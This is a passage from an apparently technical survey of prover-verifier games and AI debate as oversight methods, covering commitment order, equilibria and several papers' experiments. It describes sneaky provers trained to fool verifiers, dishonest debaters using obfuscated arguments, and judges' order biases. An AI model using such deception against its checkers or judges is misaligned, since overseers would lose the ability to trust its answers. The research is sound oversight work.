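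verifier's loss = average of −log v(correct answer | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log v("yes" | x, z)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss on a problem is 0 if the verifier is certain of the answer in question, 1 if it gives that answer a probability of 1/2, and infinite if it rules that answer out. The two losses are identical for a maze with a way through, so the players have the same goal, but their goals are opposed for a maze without one.

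### Eight orders of play

A player commits by fixing the weights of its network. Either player can commit first, or both can commit at once. The players may learn which problem they face before, between or after these commitments. These choices give eight games. For each game, Anil and colleagues ask whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol.

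| Order | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | The verifier already knows the answer |
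| Problem, both at once | No | No | The verifier already knows the answer |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier already knows the answer |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier already knows the answer |

If the verifier sees the maze before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always answer yes" when the maze has a way through and "always answer no" when it doesn't. The chosen strategy is always right for that maze and doesn't involve looking at a path. Even a weak verifier gets the right answer this way, because the definition of equilibrium assumes that each player finds its best strategy and ignores the work this takes.

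**A prover who moves first reveals nothing.** Suppose the prover commits to drawing the path whenever there is one. The verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 0 when it sees no valid path, so the prover's loss on mazes without a path is infinite. If the prover instead commits to handing in a blank page for every maze, the verifier can only give each answer a probability of 1/2, and the prover's loss is 1. The prover therefore chooses the blank page.

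The logarithm makes this result extreme, but a leading prover can also gain from hiding information when the loss is different. Garrido-Merchán gives an example from Bayesian persuasion, which studies people who commit in advance to what they will disclose. A judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who discloses everything wins 30% of cases. Suppose the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Half of the "guilty" reports are true, so the judge convicts whenever there is one, and the prosecutor wins 60% of cases.

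**The verifier ignores the prover.** When both commit at once, checking the path is an equilibrium, but so is having the prover scribble at random while the verifier ignores the drawings. The verifier has no reason to look at random scribbles, and the prover has no reason to draw paths if the verifier won't look. Garrido-Merchán notes that free messages always allow an equilibrium of this kind, known as babbling. If the verifier never learns to use the messages, the training run may have converged correctly to a bad equilibrium, and letting the prover send longer messages wouldn't help.

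### Why the verifier should lead

If the verifier commits before anyone sees the problem, all three failures disappear. The proof assumes that the verifier can choose at least one perfect rule, meaning one that is complete and sound without any errors:

1. Suppose the verifier commits to a perfect rule. The prover can't fool it, so its best response is to give a true proof whenever one exists. The verifier's loss is then 0, which is the lowest possible. Every perfect protocol is therefore an equilibrium.
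2. Suppose the verifier commits to an incomplete rule. For some problem with the answer "yes", no message convinces it fully, so its loss is above 0.
3. Suppose the verifier commits to an unsound rule. Some message fools it on a problem with the answer "no". The prover, as the follower, finds this message and uses it, so the verifier's loss is again above 0.
4. In both of these cases the verifier would do better with a perfect rule, so an imperfect one can't be part of an equilibrium.

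A verifier that commits first has to count every loophole as a loss, because the prover will respond to whatever rule the verifier chooses. Committing first also solves the babbling problem. A verifier that has been ignoring the drawings can commit to checking them, which gives the prover a reason to draw real paths.

The proof requires both a perfect rule and a prover that always finds its best response, including any true proof and any loophole. It doesn't cover problems that never occur, since they don't affect an average loss.

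The proof also doesn't address ties. A sound verifier gives the prover an infinite loss on mazes without a way through. The prover's average loss is then infinite whatever it does on the other mazes, so it has no strict incentive to help on those. This problem disappears if the prover sees the maze before choosing its strategy, or if the verifier always assigns at least a little probability to each answer, as it did in the training by Anil and colleagues.

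### What gradient training finds

Anil and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium by updating the two networks in turns. They didn't train the verifier as a true leader, because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could test whether the one they found was verifier-first.

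For a simplified game, they prove that gradient descent reaches the good protocol when both players move at once, but ends in uninformative messages when the prover moves first. The maze shows why. Suppose the prover draws the path in half of the mazes that have one and otherwise hands in a blank page. A third of the blank pages then come from mazes with a path, so the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 1/3 when it sees a blank page. The table shows what happens if the prover draws the path more often.

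| | Probability of "yes" for a blank page | Prover's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Path drawn in 50% of solvable mazes** | 1/3 | 1.19 |
| **Path drawn in 60%, verifier hasn't reacted** | 1/3 | 1.11 |
| **Path drawn in 60%, verifier has reacted** | 2/7 | 1.27 |

A prover that treats the verifier as fixed expects drawing more paths to lower its loss, so it draws more, while a prover that anticipates the verifier's reaction draws fewer. Anticipating the other's reaction makes a player a leader here, regardless of how fast each player learns. In the proof for simultaneous moves, the verifier learns much faster than the prover, yet the prover still learns to give real proofs.

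In a larger experiment, each image had 10 × 10 pixels and contained one plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argued that the plus sign was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. The verifier still accepted every true claim, and 99% to 100% of its "yes" answers were correct. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. These results come from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best on such tests.

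### When checks can fail

Verifiers make mistakes in practice, and theoretical ones are often designed to allow some. A verifier that asks random questions may sometimes accept a false claim, but it can check many more kinds of claim than one that must be certain. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore allow two kinds of error in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). The completeness error is the highest probability of rejecting a true claim from the honest prover, and the soundness error is the highest probability of accepting a false claim from any prover. They call a protocol valid if the two add up to less than 1. True claims are then always more likely to pass than false ones, so the verifier can tell them apart by repeating the check.

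Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the link between good protocols and verifier-first equilibria breaks once such errors are possible. One reason is that the verifier minimises an average. Suppose it can choose between two checks:

- The noisy check judges every claim correctly with probability 0.7, whatever the prover does.
- The selective check is always right except on two rare claims, each of which makes up 1% of cases. It always rejects one of them, which is true, and always accepts the other, which is false.

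The selective check makes mistakes in 2% of cases and the noisy one in 30%, so a verifier that minimizes mistakes on average commits to the selective check. But only the noisy check is valid. Its errors add up to 0.6, while both of the selective check's errors are 1. With the logarithmic loss, the verifier would still use the noisy check only about 7% of the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to replace averages with worst cases, so that the verifier minimises the sum of its worst error on true claims and its worst error on false ones. They prove that the valid protocols are then exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits first. The approximation can be loose. If the best protocol has a total error of 0.1, the prover's loss may be up to 0.9 above the lowest it could reach.

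They tested several protocols on Python programs, some with a subtle bug, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. A verifier that could question one or two provers over several rounds was about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. A later change in the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so the training method may explain part of this difference.

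### Training language models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They had noticed that a model trained only to answer school mathematics problems correctly wrote solutions that people found hard to check. They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are right.

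In their game, the prover writes a full solution and the verifier judges whether it is correct. One language model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover tries to write incorrect ones that do. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts again from its original weights and learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its training data mix solutions from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
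2. The verifier is frozen. The provers also start again from their original weights, and reinforcement learning trains them to convince it.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier-first equilibria of an idealised version of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The theorem allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, and it requires a reward that puts each prover's role first, so that any incorrect solution from the sneaky prover, for example, earns more than any correct one. In practice, this reward worked worse than one that gave a flat penalty to every solution the verifier found less convincing than average. They suspect that the role-first reward made the two provers develop different styles too quickly, which means a verifier can recognise who wrote a solution without checking the mathematics.

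Verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all of these provers for 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

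The researchers also asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, a gap known as the legibility tax. In a pilot, ten people also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

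### Separating the answer from the proof

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the tax in the 2024 experiment at 20 percentage points of accuracy (about 60% instead of 80%). They try to avoid it by dividing the prover's job between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers and is then frozen. A translator rewrites the solver's work to make it easy to check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one.

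Their theorem resembles the earlier one. When the verifier commits first, the translator at an equilibrium always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The translator's solutions can still be incorrect, because the solver may be wrong.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta, as solver and translator, and a smaller model as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

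| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less certain. Kim and Lee built their own version of that game and acknowledge that its prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

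It is also unclear how much legibility the system gained, because no people took part in the tests. The verifier became harder to fool between the first two rounds, and the translations became shorter and more structured. But in one published sample, the translator after eight rounds omits a step that its first version included. The problem asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The later translator calculates 126 for the second day and then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition.

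### Does training in rounds make the verifier the leader?

The provers of Kirchner and colleagues are true followers, because they train against a frozen verifier. The verifier is not quite a true leader, because nothing in its loss reflects how the next provers will respond. It learns to judge solutions that earlier provers have already written, so in effect it follows those provers.

In the editor's game, an editor who learned from past reports in this way would never check, because trusting yields 1 more than checking for any given report. The writer would stay careless, and the editor would get 1 instead of the 2.67 available to a leader.

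Prover-verifier games are more forgiving because their losses don't penalize the verifier for checking. A perfect protocol is also a Nash equilibrium, so a verifier that reaches one can't lower its loss by changing its strategy alone. The sneaky prover matters because it keeps supplying false solutions. If every solution in the training data were correct, a verifier that accepted everything would have no loss. Mixing in solutions from earlier rounds also helps the verifier keep recognizing old tricks, which may prevent the cycling that Balcan and colleagues found when each player responded only to the other's last move.

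A verifier that really led would account for how each change to its weights would change the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day describe such an update, which resembles the total gradient of Fiez and colleagues. For a large prover, the exact calculation takes too much computation. Anticipating only the prover's next learning step takes less, and Garrido-Merchán shows that even this can help in a tiny game where one player chooses x to raise xy and the other chooses y to lower it. Over fifty steps, ordinary updates increase the players' distance from the equilibrium from 0.71 to 0.91. If the first player anticipates one step of the second, the distance falls to 0.50 instead. None of the prover-verifier experiments described here trained the verifier in this way.

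Without such an update, researchers can still test whether the final verifier would make a good leader by freezing it and training new provers to fool it, as Anil and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues did. Kim and Lee end each round by training the verifier, so no translator trains against the final version. Even a verifier that passes such a test has resisted only the provers that researchers tried, while soundness requires it to resist every prover.

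Another option is to write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, which learn to convince a fixed verifier that questions them about each answer. The verifier must be sound against every prover, while the model only has to convince it on most inputs. This verifier is a real leader because its designers fix the rules before the model starts to learn. But they need to know in advance how to check an answer, which is much easier for a calculation than for an essay.

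## Does the order matter in debate between AI systems?

Nobody can write down in advance every rule for checking an essay or a research plan, but a person may still be able to settle one disputed point at a time. Debate relies on a second AI system to find that point. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer.
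2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge, who knows less than either system, reads the statements and picks the winner.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument, not every fact about Alaska and Bali. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

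Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm. With enough turns, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She must also say how many are at most 50. The counts for the two halves have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After seven rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

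### Turns and commitments

In this ideal game, the order of turns can matter because the second speaker can reply to the first, but it doesn't matter which debater commits to a strategy first. In any finite win-lose game where two players take turns and see every earlier move, one player has a strategy that beats every strategy the other could choose. Irving and colleagues note that this may no longer hold for debaters with limited computing power, because the game can then behave like one with hidden information.

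They also ran an experiment that varied the order of turns and whether the liar had to commit to an answer in advance. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The honest debater argued for the true digit, and the liar tried to get the judge to pick a false one. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed. In the other, the liar named nothing and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

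| Pixels revealed | First to move | Liar names no digit | Liar names a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Moving second helped the honest debater by 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could keep changing its answer, but by only about 3 points when the liar had to commit to one false digit early. The early commitment mattered more than the order of turns, even though the liar could choose the most promising of the nine false digits. The debaters searched for good moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows roughly what strong play can achieve rather than what a trained debater would learn.

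### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can tell which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) use the term "obfuscated arguments problem" for what happens when he can't.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. She splits the claim in two: the number has no factor below some value X, and none above it. Bob knows the argument is flawed because a fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To point reliably to a false half, he would in effect have to find a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that really isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

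A winning reply to Alice exists, but Bob can't compute it. Speaking after Alice therefore helps him little, just as moving second helped the limited defender little in the coin game.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because Bob might convince the judge that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. They are more concerned about arguments that look ordinary. In debates between people about physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. After many steps, the debater is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

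The honest debater can then say only that the argument probably has a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge has no clear way to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

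### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making one debater, Alice, write out every step of her argument. The other debater, Bob, then names one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has a million steps, both debaters have to work through all of them, but a person judges only one. Bob can find the flaw because each step is simple enough to check by itself.

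The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even if the opponent's power is unlimited. The honest strategies work against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which debater commits first.

A second version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. Alice must estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three in four. If Bob disputes this estimate, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three in four.

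The number of human judgments in this version grows with K², where K measures how much small errors in such estimates can change the final result. For an argument of a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000 for the method to save much work.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the entire argument must exist in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. For a large piece of software, for example, the programmer would have to explain in advance why every part works and answer every plausible criticism in writing.

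### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting claims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Alice the role of prover and Bob the role of estimator:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
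3. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims.
5. These numbers imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from Bob's old one in the direction Alice named, Alice gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses that amount. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.
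6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the new probability in step 5. At the start, Alice also earns a small reward proportional to the probability that Bob gives to Alice's answer.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice says this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8, Alice gains 0.5 times a factor that grows each round. Bob therefore has to be consistent and, in the end, agree with the human judge.

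Alice's false claim that the number is prime no longer works. Suppose she splits the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it doesn't contain the factor. Bob has already answered that the number certainly isn't prime, so he can consistently say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If Alice can't locate the factor either, she can't expect to gain by challenging these probabilities. Calling one too low would gain her 0.1 nine times in ten and lose her 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero.

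### Why Alice has to commit first

An honest Alice can commit to telling the truth without knowing anything about Bob. But to show that a dishonest Alice can't do well, the proof has to supply a suitable Bob for every possible Alice. It builds this Bob as follows:

1. Fix Alice's strategy, and let Bob give every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test, simple enough to compute with a few calls to Alice, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers by at least a margin δ on average.
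3. If there is one, adjust Bob's probabilities to reduce the difference, and look again.
4. After a number of adjustments at most proportional to 2^q/δ², where q is the number of subclaims, no such test remains.

Alice's own choices of a direction and a subclaim are among these tests, so Alice can gain only a little in each round. Once built, Bob consults Alice's strategy many times, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe as playing Alice against herself. Bob can do this only if Alice's strategy is already fixed. If Bob had to commit first, Alice could choose a strategy with a test that this Bob doesn't pass. The theorem therefore limits Alice's score only when Alice commits first. By weak duality, Alice can do at least as well by committing second, and perhaps better.

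The order of turns is the same whoever commits first. In each round Alice speaks both before and after Bob gives the probabilities.

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice always faces something close to a best response. This resembles Jin and colleagues' result that a player who learns much faster behaves like a follower.

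The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but its construction can't be used to find one in practice, because every adjustment requires the true answers. Bob's size can also grow in proportion to 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can use only a few subclaims per round. Finally, the result holds on average over questions, so Alice can still give wrong answers to a small share of them.

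### The stability condition and the corrected theorem

The new protocol is also harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many subclaims at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when the correct answers to the subclaims are changed at random, in any pattern that makes each answer wrong with probability at most ε.

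If a claim requires all q of its subclaims to be true, making a randomly chosen one false changes each answer with probability only 1/q but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is q. If a claim requires only a majority of its subclaims to be true, and two thirds of them are, a quarter of the true ones would have to become false to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

Stability limits how well Bob can hide a lie. To shift a claim's probability by e, Bob has to shift at least one subclaim's probability by e/ρ or more. Alice continues with the subclaim where Bob's error is largest, so after d rounds of splitting the error is still at least e/ρᵈ. The scale of the scores grows by a factor of ρ each round to compensate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob gains e/256 from the first lie but loses at least e/64 later, either to the human judge or by becoming honest and contradicting an earlier number.

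The first version of the theorem, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly. It limited changes in the conditional probabilities of the subclaims, meaning the probability of one answer given others. The corrected version of July 2026 limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. The difference matters when errors are linked. If exactly one of ten true subclaims, chosen at random, becomes false, each overall probability changes by only 0.1. But once we know that nine are still true, the tenth is certain to be false. The corrected definition has to allow for this pattern, which a limit on conditional probabilities can exclude. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the three original authors, found and fixed the mistake.

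An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because the half of the proof that protects against false claims doesn't require stability. But the protocol may reject a true claim if Alice can support it only with an unstable argument, as in much of mathematics.

### Making honesty a dominant strategy

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob no longer estimates probabilities:

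1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and labels each one true or false. Under a rule that everyone has agreed on, such as a majority vote, the labels must lead to Alice's answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the labels. If the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with Alice's label for it.
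4. After d rounds, the judge checks the last label. Alice wins if it is right.

The measure in step 2 is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable when the labels are correct. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, which is the sensitivity. He then draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, the false labels form one of these sets, so Bob draws a subclaim with a false label with probability at least 1/ρ.

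Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice labels 66 of them as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are false. Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a sensitivity of about 3.9. Checking one of the 66 at random finds a false label with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4, even if Bob has no idea which papers are mislabelled.

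If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false label would overturn the result. The sensitivity is 50, and Bob may have to check all 50 papers to find the error. With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice loses for relying on such a narrow majority, even if the count is correct.

The advantage grows with the number of rounds. With three rounds of 99 subclaims each, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final questions. A single debate requires at most one human judgment, and if the sensitivity is at most 4 in every round, it catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Repeating the debate 64 times catches a false answer at least 63% of the time, and 293 repetitions are enough for 99%.

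Bob's rule depends only on the labels Alice has given, not on how Alice chose them, so the guarantee is the same whether Bob commits to the rule before or after Alice commits to a strategy. An honest Alice wins against every Bob, provided Alice can solve the subclaims and find a split that isn't too sensitive. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both players. For Bob this is only approximately true, since a Bob who knew which label was false would do better to pick it than to draw at random. With enough repetitions, however, the random rule wins almost every time, and it does so on each individual question rather than on average.

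The order of turns still matters. If Bob drew one of the papers before Alice labelled them all, and Alice saw the draw, she could label that paper correctly and lie about the others. As in the coin game, the draw has to stay hidden until Alice has moved.

The protocol doesn't make every obfuscated argument easy to refute. In the prime-number example, Alice has to rule out around 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates if the factors have 1,024 bits each. Splitting the candidates into many subclaims at once makes the argument too sensitive, because a single false subclaim overturns it. Splitting them in half each round keeps the sensitivity at 2, but it takes about 1,024 rounds to reach single numbers. A judge who limits both sensitivity and the number of rounds therefore excludes the argument.

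### How many questions any protocol needs

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ in each of d rounds, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions about human judgment. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 questions. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge.

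For any checker that asks fewer questions, some set of changed answers would overturn the conclusion but probably go unexamined, so the checker can't reliably tell the original argument from the altered one. The count includes questions that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. The bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because the debaters have to work through the whole tree even though a person may answer only one question.

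The proof assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn a judgment is to ask for it. Some proof systems in mathematics avoid such limits by using the internal structure of the calculation they check. Li and colleagues doubt this would work for human judgment, since it would require something like reading the code behind a person's decisions. They leave open whether weaker assumptions about the structure of human judgment could help, or whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's own ability to solve the subclaims.

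### Experiments with the order of turns

Experiments with language models have mostly studied the order of turns. Irving and colleagues had suggested three ways to correct an unfair order: let both debaters write at the same time, hold two debates and swap the roles in the second, or give one side bonus points, as in the board game Go.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the first method. In each round, both debaters wrote their arguments having seen only the earlier rounds. The questions were about stories that the judges couldn't read. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. An argument's position in the transcript biased the model judges, so Khan and colleagues had them judge each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

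Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous and sequential debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In a sequential debate, Bob could read Alice's argument from the same round before replying, so he had the last word. They thought this might favour Bob, but found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy between the two formats. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one also had no significant effect. The order may have mattered little because the models made little use of the chance to rebut each other.

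*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that most models ranked about the same in simultaneous and sequential debates, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did better in simultaneous ones and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in sequential ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous debates because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker in sequential ones.

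*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found a strong effect in the opposite direction. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side defending the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In 72 debates where the researchers hadn't planted a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. The judges' choices in those debates depended much more on who spoke first than on who was right. Since they chose between two sides, they picked the first speaker 75% of the time when that speaker was right and 68% when that speaker was wrong.

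These experiments mix different effects. A later speaker can respond to more arguments, which should be an advantage, but a judge may also favour an argument because of its place in the transcript. Having the debaters write at the same time removes only the first effect, because one argument still appears above the other. *When Order Matters* (2026), which studies groups of models that answer in sequence, adds that the speaking order also affects what later speakers write. Swapping two finished arguments on the page can't reproduce this effect, so the study reran the debates in reverse order.

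None of these comparisons tests the order of commitment, because debaters adapt their strategies to each other during training, and swapping the speakers afterward doesn't change which one adapted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) comes closer to the question by training debaters against copies of themselves, although neither side leads in self-play. One of its tests used single-turn debates with no rebuttals, so the judge saw the same format as when two consultants independently argue for opposite answers. In the second half of training, judges were still more accurate with models trained for debate than with models trained as consultants, at every stage except the last. Training against an opponent seems to have made the arguments more useful to the judge, even when the debaters couldn't reply to each other.

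## What does a duality gap mean when a system is tested?

Developers who test several defences against several attacks can use a table of the results to find the game's value when the defender commits first and when the attacker does. Suppose the table has two defences and two attacks, and each cell gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
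| **Defence 1** | 10% | 70% |
| **Defence 2** | 60% | 20% |

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the higher number in the row, which is 70% for defence 1 and 60% for defence 2. The defender therefore chooses defence 2, which gives a defender-first value of 60%. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the lower number in the column, which is 10% for attack A and 20% for attack B. The attacker therefore chooses attack B, which gives an attacker-first value of 20%.

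Secret randomisation closes this gap of 40 percentage points. If the defender uses defence 1 with probability 0.4, attack A succeeds 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 60% = 40% of the time, and attack B succeeds 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% of the time. An attacker who chooses between A and B with a fair coin also succeeds 40% of the time against either defence, so the value is 40% whichever side moves first.

### Three readings of the gap

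The gap can be read as how much being observed hurts the defender. The defender faces a rate of 60% when the attacker can see its choice, and 20% when the defender can see the attacker's choice.

The gap is also the most that either side could gain by hiding its choice. An attacker who always uses attack B succeeds at least 20% of the time, so a defender who hides its choice can't guarantee a lower rate than that. The best visible defence guarantees a rate of at most 60%, so secrecy can lower the guaranteed rate by at most 40 points. In this table, it lowers the rate by 20 points. Likewise, a defender who always uses defence 2 keeps the rate at or below 60%, so an attacker who hides its choice gains at most 40 points over the 20% it could get by announcing attack B. Neither limit covers an attack or defence that is missing from the table.

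In research on training, "duality gap" often describes one pair of strategies instead of a whole game. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, use this definition:

gap of the pair (x, y) = max over y′ of L(x, y′) − min over x′ of L(x′, y).

The duality gap is the loss when a new attacker best responds to the current defender, minus the loss when a new defender best responds to the current attacker. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so it measures how far training is from equilibrium.

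For defence 1 and attack A, the gap of the pair is 70 − 10 = 60 points, which has three parts:

- Defence 1 has a worst case of 70%, which is 10 points above the defender-first value.
- The gap of the game itself is 40 points.
- Attack A guarantees the attacker only 10%, which is 10 points below the attacker-first value.

Better training can remove the 10 points on either side, but no pair of single, fixed choices can have a gap below 40 points. The two mixed strategies above have a gap of zero.

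### What a static test leaves out

A static test fills in one or a few cells of the table. If a developer tests defence 1 only on attack A, the result is 10%, but an adaptive attacker will use attack B and succeed 70% of the time. The loss against an adaptive attacker is the highest number in the row, so a static test gives only a lower bound on it.

Adding the duality gap to the static result doesn't give an upper limit either. Here the sum is 10% + 40 points = 50%, still below 70%. The gap compares the best choices of the two sides, and defence 1 isn't the defender's best choice.

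Suppose someone discovers attack C, which succeeds 80% of the time against both defences. The attacker will use it whether it moves first or second, and mixing the defences doesn't help. Every value is therefore 80% and the gap is zero, but the defender is worse off than before. A zero gap means that the order of moves doesn't matter, but the system can still be unsafe.

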